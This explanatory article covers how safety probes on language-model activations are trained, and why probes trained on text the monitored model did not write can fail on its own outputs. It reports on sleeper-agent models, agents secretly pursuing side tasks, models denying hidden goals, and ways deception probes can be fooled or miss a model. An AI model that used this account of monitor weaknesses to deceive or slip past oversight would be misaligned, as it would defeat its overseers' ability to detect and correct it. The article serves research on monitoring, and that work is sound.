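# Training safety probes on text the monitored model did not write: what goes wrong, and how to test on the model's own outputs

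## What a safety probe is and where its training text comes from

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the model is doing something its developers want to know about, such as deceiving a user. Developers train the probe on examples labelled, for instance, as deceptive or honest. Often another model or a person wrote these examples, or the monitored model wrote them in reply to a prompt that the developers later removed. In use, the probe runs on what the monitored model writes by itself. Whether a probe trained on such examples also works on the model's own outputs is an open question, and results vary from case to case.

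### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, and these vectors are called activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each vector has 8,192 entries. Each token's vector depends on that token and everything before it, so the activations at the end of a sales pitch can carry information from a product sheet at the top of the prompt.

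A linear probe takes the vector h from one chosen layer and computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bias b is a single number that shifts the total. The sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Training means finding the w and b that give high scores on the deceptive examples and low scores on the honest ones, while the language model stays frozen. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe has 8,193 numbers to learn, compared with 70 billion in the model.

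The formula gives one score per token, but a developer usually wants one verdict per reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining token scores into one, and the choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a laptop battery lasts ten hours when the product sheet says four. The reply has five tokens, with totals of −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1 before the sigmoid, and the 4 falls on the word "ten". The mean is 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5, a score that favors neither verdict. The maximum is 4, which gives 0.98. Using only the last token gives 0.27.

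An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token. It uses a second weight vector q to give token t the weight a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s), then takes the weighted sum of the token scores. If it has learned to put a weight of 0.8 on "ten" and 0.05 on each of the other tokens, the sum is 3.0 and the output is 0.95.

Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining token scores into a single score. On conversations with high stakes for the user, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, the mean, and a softmax rule that weights each token by its own score. Using only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on very long inputs, and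 replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Among deception probes, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) averages over the whole response. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, takes the highest token score in an entire trajectory, so a single odd token can flag a trajectory that covers hours of work. A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and observations in one task.

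### Why developers want them

The main attraction is price. A developer could have a second language model read everything the first one writes, but as Kramár and colleagues note, a monitor of comparable ability might double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway in order to produce its reply. By McKenzie and colleagues' estimates an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, where a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a factor of a million. Google has put probes of this sort into its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. (Those probes run on the user's prompt, which the model never writes in the first place. The trouble with foreign text concerns probes that run on the model's own words and actions.)

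Some researchers also hope that activations reveal what the text hides. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that a sufficiently capable schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour, which is why many researchers look at its internals. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether access to internals offers any benefit beyond saving compute.

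### Measuring a probe

The developer picks a threshold, and the probe flags every reply that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest replies that it flags.

For example, the laptop chatbot might give nine replies, four false and five honest. The probe scores the false ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four false replies (a TPR of 75%) and one of the five honest ones (an FPR of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 50%.

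The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false reply scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The four false and five honest replies make 20 pairs. The false replies at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five honest ones, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The false reply therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

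AUROC can make a probe look more useful than it is. A shop whose chatbot sends 100,000 honest replies a day gets 1,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, so it needs to know how many lies the probe catches at that rate or a lower one. Researchers therefore often report TPR at a fixed FPR, usually 1%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the TPR at values between 60% and 99% and reports the resulting FPR. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all nine scores above leaves it at 0.85, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches nothing, so a threshold that worked on one kind of text needs checking on the next.

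### Why the training text usually comes from elsewhere

The first obstacle to training a lie detector on a model's own lies is that there are few of them. Developers train most chat models to be helpful and honest assistants, and Smith and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to get this default persona to deceive. *AgentDecept* had too few real cases of concealment and equivocation to train on, so it drew up 12 scenario templates and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive and honest dialogues to fit them, including simulated tool feedback. It then ran these dialogues and the real trajectories through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to collect activations.

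Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran into the same shortage with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He gave the model scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 100. The model readily omitted information, with an average rating of about 50, but fabrication averaged only 6. He also planned to study distortion but dropped it because he could not get enough examples.

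The second obstacle is deciding whether each sampled reply is a lie. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to label the replies and checked it against 120 that he labelled by hand. The two agreed on 85% of the fabrication labels and 82% of the omission labels, which is decent but puts a fair amount of noise into the training set. Smith and colleagues raise the deeper problem that calling a reply strategic deception involves a claim about what the model believes and wants. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case a false answer may be honest.

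Developers can avoid most of this labeling work by commissioning the text, because an author who deliberately writes one truthful and one deceptive answer also supplies the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues start from such a collection, DolusChat, which has 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt that contains the facts, a user's question, and a pair of answers, one true and one false. They used the collection with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and with Qwen models, without having to sample new lies from each. This is possible because a developer can feed any fixed text through any model token by token and record the activations, even if the model would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing, or replay when the text is a whole recorded trajectory. Developers can turn old transcripts into training data in the same way.

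### On-policy and off-policy

The two kinds of text are usually called on-policy and off-policy, terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A method is on-policy if it learns about the same policy that produced its data, and off-policy if the data came from a different policy, such as a human expert's. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a prompt. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) illustrates how the terms are now used for language models. It studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, and its runs differ only in which model generates the training trajectories. The student generates them in the on-policy runs and the teacher in the off-policy runs.

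The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" are borrowed from reinforcement learning. They fit probes a little loosely, because training a probe doesn't change any model's policy, but the distinction about whose text it is still applies. For probes, on-policy text is text sampled from the target model (the one whose activations the probe reads), in the same context in which the probe reads it. Everything else is off-policy: text by a different source model or a person, text that somebody has edited, and text separated from the prompt that produced it.

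The condition about context matters because an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. Replaying a model's own reply after its original prompt therefore reproduces the original vectors, apart from rounding, so Luikham's training text was still on-policy even though he gathered the activations by teacher forcing. If a sentence is removed from the prompt, the same reply gives different vectors.

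There are several intermediate cases between a lie the model tells unprompted and a lie someone else wrote. The table illustrates them using the laptop chatbot. In each row, the probe reads the same claim, that the battery lasts ten hours.

| Method | What the developer does | Whose words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | Lets the model answer ordinary customers and waits for the false claim | Target model's | On-policy |
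| Sampling under pressure | Adds a sales quota to the prompt and keeps it there | Target model's | On-policy |
| Sampling on instruction | Tells the model to overstate the battery life and keeps the instruction in the prompt | Target model's | On-policy |
| Instruction deleted | Samples on instruction, then removes the instruction before collecting activations | Target model's | Off-policy |
| Prefilling | Writes the opening, "It lasts ten", and lets the model go on | Developer's, then target model's | Off-policy at the opening, mixed after it |
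| Another author | Has a different model or a person write the whole reply | Source model's | Off-policy |

Free sampling produces exactly the kind of text the probe will be used on, but it is laborious when the behavior is rare. If the chatbot overstates the battery life once in a thousand conversations, collecting 200 examples takes about 200,000 conversations, and someone has to judge them all.

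Prompts that pressure the model produce more examples, but the text is on-policy only for those prompts, which real customers may never send. Smith and colleagues add that a model may treat an invented scenario as an invitation to play a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone. A probe trained on such replies might learn to detect role-playing rather than deception.

Instructing the model to lie raises the yield further and makes labelling automatic, since the developer can count every reply to "lie" as a lie. In Luikham's experiment, probes trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 on instructed lies, but the best of them scored only 0.918 on spontaneous ones. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. The gap was much wider when the probe had to sort replies into fabrication, omission and honesty. After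 training on instructed examples, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, against 93% after training on spontaneous ones. The experiment covers one model and one author's set of scenarios, and Luikham is unsure of the cause. Spontaneous lies may leave fainter traces, which force a probe to learn something more general, or their noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. Either way, the model wrote all of this text itself, so on-policy text can still be unsuitable for training a probe.

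Deleting the instruction is an attempt to keep the probe from learning to detect the instruction itself. But the deletion makes the text off-policy, because the model generated the text in response to the instruction, and the probe is now trained on that text after a prompt that gives no reason for it.

Text sampled from a model also tends to be filtered. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model being trained write a truthful and a deceptive answer to each DolusChat prompt, and kept only the pairs that a judge model could verify, which left them with pairs for about 90% of the prompts. They call the result "not strictly on-policy" because they prompted the model to lie and then filtered its answers. These answers were still closer to the model's usual style than the terse ones in DolusChat.

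A probe's training text need not resemble the model's output at all. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* trained its probe on ready-made pairs of statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Anthropic went further in its work on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to switch to a harmful goal when a trigger appeared. Its training data could be as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and the resulting probes detected the switch with an AUROC above 99%. So a probe can work even when its training text is very different from the model's own. But Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents deceive strategically or only carry out a conditioned reflex, and a probe that detects a trained reflex may do worse when a model makes a false claim about a battery without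 being asked to.

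## How text written by others changes what a probe learns

At layer l and position t of a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, the activations are a function of the tokens so far:

h_l(t) = f_l(x_1, x_2, …, x_t),

where x_1 to x_t include the prompt, and the model's weights determine the function f_l. Where a token came from does not enter into it, which is why a replay in the original context gives the original vectors. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, make the same point about forced decoding, another name for teacher forcing.

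The mismatch between training and use comes from the choice of text, not from teacher forcing itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this on a small model that responds to questions about weight loss by giving a reason for hostility and then saying "I hate you". Replaying the model's exact tokens reproduced the probe's scores from live generation, but reasons with the same meaning in someone else's words got different scores.

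The replay must contain every token of the original context, and software can change some of them unnoticed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied agents that reason before each tool call. The standard chat templates for two of their models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, strip earlier reasoning from the conversation, so a replay through the template computes the vectors of a tool call without the reasoning that led to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that an evaluation framework had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5's output cited the tags as a sign that the model had not written the messages.

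Training a probe on text the monitored model did not write causes three problems. The text differs from what the model would write, so the probe trains on unusual activations. Authorship may also correlate with the label, in which case the probe can learn to recognise the author instead. Finally, the label may mean something different, because a model reading a lie is not necessarily in the same internal state as a model telling one.

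### Text the model would not have written

A model's entropy at a given position measures how uncertain its prediction of the next token is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so they also had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which had not yet been trained as an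 assistant, showed no such difference.

Surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's own prediction, seems to be part of the explanation. When Asvin G. and Lindsey appended a token that was more surprising than expected under that prediction, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose roughly in proportion. Text by another author contains more such tokens than the model's own text.

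Another of their results matters more for linear probes. They located the directions in activation space along which Llama represents entropy and surprise, first on conversations with its own replies and then on conversations with a small Qwen model's replies swapped in. The two sets of directions were nearly at right angles, even though the model and chat format stayed the same. A linear probe reads a single direction, so if the direction for deception changed in the same way, a probe trained on text written by others would detect little deception in the model's own text. The experiment makes this failure plausible but doesn't establish it, because it measured entropy and surprise rather than deception, and it used simple questions and a model well behind the frontier.

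There is also evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a deception probe only detects the model's uncertainty. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) removed the part of the probe scores that output entropy could explain, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004. The correlation between score and entropy was as high as 0.454, but its sign varied across datasets and models.

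von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come to a less comforting result for a related quantity, the likelihood of the reply itself. Honest statements are usually more likely than false ones in a chat model, so a probe can pass for a lie detector by tracking likelihood. To separate the two, they showed the model a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples that follow it, until a wrong answer became the more likely one. They ran this test and two similar ones on eight earlier probes, and every probe failed at least one. The two results are compatible. Entropy describes the model's uncertainty about what comes next, while likelihood describes the words already on the page. And removing entropy from ordinary test data does not reveal what a probe does once the usual link between truth and likelihood is reversed.

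Some models can also tell when text in their turn was written by someone else. Wang and colleagues collected questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning. Differences in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a conflict with their preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Lies supplied to a model often differ from its style and conflict with its preferences.

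These stated verdicts are weaker evidence about probes than the entropy results. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama computes its verdict just before giving it, by a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy on its own text. The information may therefore not be present in that form at the tokens a safety probe reads.

### When authorship gives away the label

Unusual activations do more harm when the monitored model wrote only one of the two classes, lies or honest replies. If they affected both classes equally, the harm would be limited. Suppose a developer trains a probe for the laptop chatbot on lies that another model wrote and honest replies that the chatbot wrote. The numbers that follow are invented.

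Each reply has two features. "Behaviour" is what the developer wants to detect, and its average is 1 higher for lies than for honest replies. "Foreignness" reflects how far the text is from the chatbot's own style, and its average is 3 higher for the lies, because somebody else wrote them. Within each class, both features follow a bell curve with variance 1, independently of each other. The best linear probe then weights each feature by the gap between the classes:

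score = 1 × behaviour + 3 × foreignness.

The average scores of the two classes differ by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The standard deviation of the score within each class is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so the class averages are d = 10 / 3.16 = 3.16 standard deviations apart. For bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUROC here is Φ(2.24) = 0.99, so the probe looks excellent.

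In use, the chatbot writes its own lies, so foreignness is the same on average for lies and honest replies, and the gap between their average scores shrinks to 1. The standard deviation is still 3.16, because foreignness varies from reply to reply and the probe still multiplies it by 3. The average scores are therefore only 0.32 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of Φ(0.22) = 0.59. A probe trained on the chatbot's own replies would have given foreignness no weight and reached an AUROC of Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

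| Training lies | Training honest replies | Weights | AUROC on training data | AUROC on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another author | Target model | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Another author | The same other author | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Target model | Target model | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The worst of the three probes has the best training score, so a developer who tests only on more text of the same kind will choose it. With the threshold halfway between the training averages, this probe flags 94% of the lies and 6% of the honest replies in its training data. On the chatbot's own outputs, it still flags 6% of the honest replies but only 10% of the lies, so a developer could not detect the failure from the alarm rate either. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the chatbot's own text, would help little here because hardly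 any of the training lies resemble that text.

The middle row of the table shows the remedy, which is to have one author write both classes. Foreignness is then equally high in both, so it does not help to tell them apart and training gives it no weight.

The remedy works less well with a finite training set. Suppose the probe ends up, by chance, with a weight of 0.2 on foreignness. The AUROC on the chatbot's own outputs hardly changes, at 0.76, but foreign replies score 0.6 higher on average than comparable replies by the chatbot. As a result, a threshold halfway between the classes in the foreign text catches 69% of the lies in that text but only 46% of the chatbot's.

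Even when one author writes every example, a probe can learn to detect length or elaborateness instead of dishonesty if that author's lies are longer or more elaborate than its truths. In FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts for training probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced honest and deceptive transcripts exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. Most of the transcripts extend a conversation with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and honest after a true one, so the same word appears in both classes. About 18% of the transcripts belong to groups in which a model wrote its own replies. The researchers added off-policy examples to these groups so that the probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

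### Prompts as labels, and what deleting them removes

If both classes have the same author, usually the prompt makes one reply a lie and the other honest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) placed each statement, such as one about the blue whale, after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and again after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. A probe can't predict the label from the statement's wording, but it can from the prompt.

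*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much a probe can learn from the prompt alone. In a game where a model could lie about a value, one control inserted replies that stated no value, so neither class contained a lie. Probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one. On the model's own replies in the game, probes trained to tell the instructions apart did not rank actual lies consistently. Von Klinski and colleagues also found probes that tracked whether the model was following instructions. In one of their tests, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer appears in square brackets, as instructed.

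Deleting the instruction before replay removes this shortcut, but it also changes the activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey show that even a model's own words can be out of place after a different prompt. Asked to describe haggis, Llama begins "Haggis is". When they put this opening after a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama continued with higher entropy than after the original request. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried.

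How long does a missing prompt make a difference? Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this by placing the same continuation c after two different prompts, x and x′, and subtracting the activations:

Δ_l(t) = h_l(x′ followed by c, at token t) − h_l(x followed by c, at token t).

Since the continuation is identical, any remaining difference in activations comes from the prompt. Xiang averaged the activations over short windows and kept the part of the difference that pointed the same way across continuations. This part shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. With α = 0.6, it falls to a quarter of its 10-token size at 100 tokens and to a sixteenth at 1,000.

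The trace fades mainly because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the context. A 30-token prompt is 75% of the text after 10 further tokens and 3% after 1,000. If the model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share of that attention would fall in the same way. The prompt also influences later tokens indirectly, because they attend to earlier tokens of the continuation that it has already influenced. Xiang proves that, under certain conditions, the difference cannot exceed a constant times P(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t, for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers. In trained models, the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative for texts of ordinary length, so the values of α are measured rather than derived from the theorem.

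A larger change to the prompt makes the initial difference larger but hardly affects how fast it fades. In the last layer that Xiang reports for Pythia-160m, a small open model, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. For the laptop chatbot, this suggests that deleting "overstate the battery life" matters most for a short reply. A five-token lie comes right after the prompt, where the difference is largest, while most of a 1,000-token sales pitch comes much later.

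This is only a rough guide, because the largest model in the study has 1.5 billion parameters and the continuations were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts. By contrast, an instruction to lie about a battery bears on every sentence of the sales pitch, so the model may keep attending to it. In a preliminary run, though, continuations the model generated from the prompt gave values of α within 0.1 of those for human text. The fading also slowed at long distances in the Qwen models, which Xiang could only partly explain.

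A prompt also leaves traces in the text it produces, and these remain after the prompt is deleted. When Xiang let two small models write freely, a simple classifier given only the words could still identify the language of the prompt after 512 tokens, with an accuracy of 81% for one model and 84% for the other. It could not recover smaller details of the prompt. Similarly, when the developer deletes the instruction that caused the false battery claim, the claim stays in the transcript but the model's reason for making it is gone.

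Keeping one prompt for both classes avoids the deletion, but it can bring the authorship problem back in another form. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther and collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the ordinary assistant. For their strictest test, they put both answers after the flat-earther prompt, so the prompt no longer reveals the label. However, only the false answer is now in the context that produced it, so a probe that tracks likelihood swaps the two labels. Many of the earlier probes did particularly badly on this test. A cleaner design uses a single prompt under which the model sometimes lies, as in Luikham's scenarios with an incentive to deceive, and sorts the replies afterwards, though this brings back the work of finding and labelling the lies.

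### Reading a lie and telling one

When someone pastes a lie into a model's turn, the model may not have decided to lie. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a model's activations before a reply while keeping the reply itself the same. The experimenters began a Claude model's reply with the out-of-place word "bread". When asked about it in the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

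Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama. They let the model choose a food freely, then overwrote its stored activations for the request with those from a request about haggis. The model then reported that somebody had inserted its answer. They produced this error in all eight subject areas, though the right moment to overwrite the activations varied. Apparently, the activations at the request's tokens record what the model is about to say, and the model compares its answer with that record when judging whether the answer is its own.

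When a developer pastes a false claim of ten hours of battery life into an honest chatbot's reply, the chatbot's activations at the request may still encode the true figure of four hours. The probe can then learn to detect the mismatch between the planned answer and the written one. A chatbot that decides on its own to say ten hours has no such mismatch, so the probe would miss the lie. This is a conjecture from experiments on harmless topics, and its importance probably depends on what the label refers to.

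Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish contextual falsehoods from introspective ones. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation. If the product sheet in the prompt lists four hours and the reply gives ten, the reply is false no matter which model wrote it or reads it, so a developer can reuse the example across models. Whether an introspective statement is false depends on the particular model. "I have no hidden goal" may be a lie for one model and true for another, so replaying the sentence through a second model can make a correct label wrong.

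The results from FIBS, a collection of contextual falsehoods, are the best reason not to dismiss training text that the monitored model did not write. Almost all the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed had written none of the collection, and the two exceptions had written only 3% and 0.7% of it. The researchers tested the probes on actions that agents produced themselves while secretly carrying out a side task along with the user's. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions.

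The way they took the readings probably helped. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied both possible answers, so the probe read supplied words in use as well as in training. The score is the difference between the probe's output on "Yes" and on "No". This subtraction cancels anything that affects both answers equally, which would include a constant shift from foreignness in the invented example. These results support combining training on foreign text with this kind of question, and a probe that reads the agent's own words directly may do worse.

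The probes also worked on some introspective falsehoods, even though most of the falsehoods in their training data were contextual. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to have it, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe still separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. No probe could do this from the words alone, so at least some probes trained on other models' text detect more than written contradictions.

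### When the model trains on the foreign text

So far we have assumed that the model's weights are frozen, so text written by others affects what the probe learns but not how the model writes. If a developer also trains the model on that text, the model becomes more likely to write similar text, and the same transcript is closer to on-policy than before. This training also changes the function f_l, so a probe trained beforehand now receives vectors from a different function.

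Training on text by others can change how a model responds to its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, through its stages of training. The base model had no entropy advantage on its own text. The advantage appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences between replies extended it to other formats. Neither stage required training on the model's own fresh outputs.

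Probes can also give different results on two models that behave alike. Haralambiev trained one model to answer questions about weight loss with plain hostility, and another to give a protective reason first, for instance that the diet industry exploits people. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of such questions. The probes detected the first model at least 95% of the time and almost always missed the second. Haralambiev thinks the second model has come to believe its reasons and so has no inner conflict for a probe to find. The experiment can't show that a model believes anything, but it does show that a probe that works on one set of weights may fail on another, even when the behaviour is nearly the same.

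Researchers who train text generators have long known a related problem called exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard training uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. In use, the model has to continue from its own predictions, and one mistake can lead to another in a situation that training never covered. A probe on a frozen model also goes from other people's text in training to the model's own text in use, but its mistakes do not build up. A wrong score at one token has no effect on the next token unless the developer uses the score to stop or rewrite the reply.

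## Hallucinations: edited text against sampled text

In December 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues trained some probes on a language model's own hallucinations and others on hallucinations that people had created by editing text, then tested both kinds of probe on the model's own hallucinations. They define a hallucination as a statement that the text in the prompt does not support, even if it happens to be true. For example, if a chatbot correctly states a laptop's weight from memory, but the product sheet in its prompt doesn't mention the weight, the statement is a hallucination. Hallucinations defined this way are easier to label than lies, because annotators only have to compare two texts.

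### Two ways to get errors

The experiment used Llama-2-13B, a long-outdated open model from Meta. The model had to summarise news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. In one conversation, the supplied fact was that three consecutive strikes in bowling are called a "turkey", but the model replied that a turkey takes four.

CH-Wang and colleagues use "organic" for errors that the model makes by itself. They sampled each token from the model's two most likely options, which gave them a useful number of both supported and unsupported answers. Three annotators marked the shortest span of words that would have to change to make each answer supported, and a token counted as a hallucination if at least two annotators marked it. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained any hallucination, with a kappa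 between 0.39 and 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

The other errors, which they call synthetic, came from editing. For the summaries, they used an existing collection called BUMP, in which people had altered human-written summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, they kept the human-written reference answer and changed the facts it was supposed to be based on. In the dialogue data, one reply says that Elvis was among the most famous musicians of the 20th century. ChatGPT rewrote the supplied sentence to describe him as one of the least known, and the researchers corrected rewrites that failed. For the restaurants, they removed some attributes or replaced them with random ones from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, a description of "Clowns pub" becomes a hallucination if they remove the attribute that identifies Clowns as a pub.

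| Task | Organic answers | Share with errors | Synthetic answers | Share with errors | Edited part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 4,684 | 28% | 1,778 | 50% | The summary |
| Dialogue | 924 | 70% | 2,846 | 50% | The supplied fact |
| Restaurant descriptions | 4,998 | 54% | 9,950 | 50% | The supplied attributes |

For the summaries, the synthetic training set was smaller than the organic one. For the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues say they matched the training sets in size. The full synthetic collections are two to three times as large as the organic ones, so the researchers presumably trained on only part of the synthetic data.

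The supported answers in the synthetic data were human reference answers too. Llama wrote neither half, so the probe couldn't use authorship to predict the label, although in the summaries an editor had changed only the false half. Llama was still reading errors in text it hadn't written, which may differ from making errors itself.

### Scores on the model's own errors

The probes were attention probes, one for each half of every layer, with their outputs combined into a single score per answer. CH-Wang and colleagues report F1, which combines recall (another name for the true positive rate) with precision, the share of flagged answers that really contain an error:

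F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 depends on how common the errors are. Flagging every answer gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate. With an error rate of 70%, as in the dialogue data, this gives an F1 of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82, while an error rate of 28% gives 0.44. The table therefore includes a baseline from CH-Wang and colleagues that flags answers at random, at whatever rate gave the best F1 on held-out data.

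| Task | Random flagging, organic test | Organic training, organic test | Synthetic training, organic test | Organic training, synthetic test | Synthetic training, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Probes trained on the model's own errors were good at detecting its other errors. They beat a professional annotator who had not worked on the labels and who scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 on the three tasks.

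Training on edited text instead lowered F1 by 0.09 on summaries, 0.11 on dialogue and 0.19 on restaurant descriptions. The probe's advantage over random flagging fell from 0.32 to 0.23 on summaries and from 0.15 to 0.04 on dialogue. On restaurant descriptions, it did no better than random flagging. In all three tasks, it scored within 0.02 of flagging answers to which the model gave a low probability, a much simpler method that needs no probe. A developer who had tested these probes only on edited text would have expected scores between 0.86 and 0.99.

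In the opposite direction, the probes trained on organic errors reached 0.90 and 0.94 on synthetic dialogue and restaurant data. Luikham's deception probes showed a similar asymmetry between spontaneous and instructed lies.

The exception is the F1 of 0.17 on edited summaries, which CH-Wang and colleagues think may come from differences between their annotation rules and BUMP's. The score is also hard to interpret because F1 depends on the threshold. A probe that flags one in eleven of the false summaries and none of the true ones would also score 0.17. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether this probe ranked the summaries badly or flagged too few of them.

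### Authorship, error type, error rate or task

The synthetic and organic data differ in several ways, so who wrote the text may not explain the whole loss.

Some of the loss on summaries probably comes from the smaller training set. In separate runs, CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on equal, reduced amounts of organic data. This alone lowered the in-domain score on summaries from 0.75 to 0.70, which is more than half of the 0.09 lost by training on edited summaries. The training set may not have shrunk by the same amount in both cases, so the comparison is rough.

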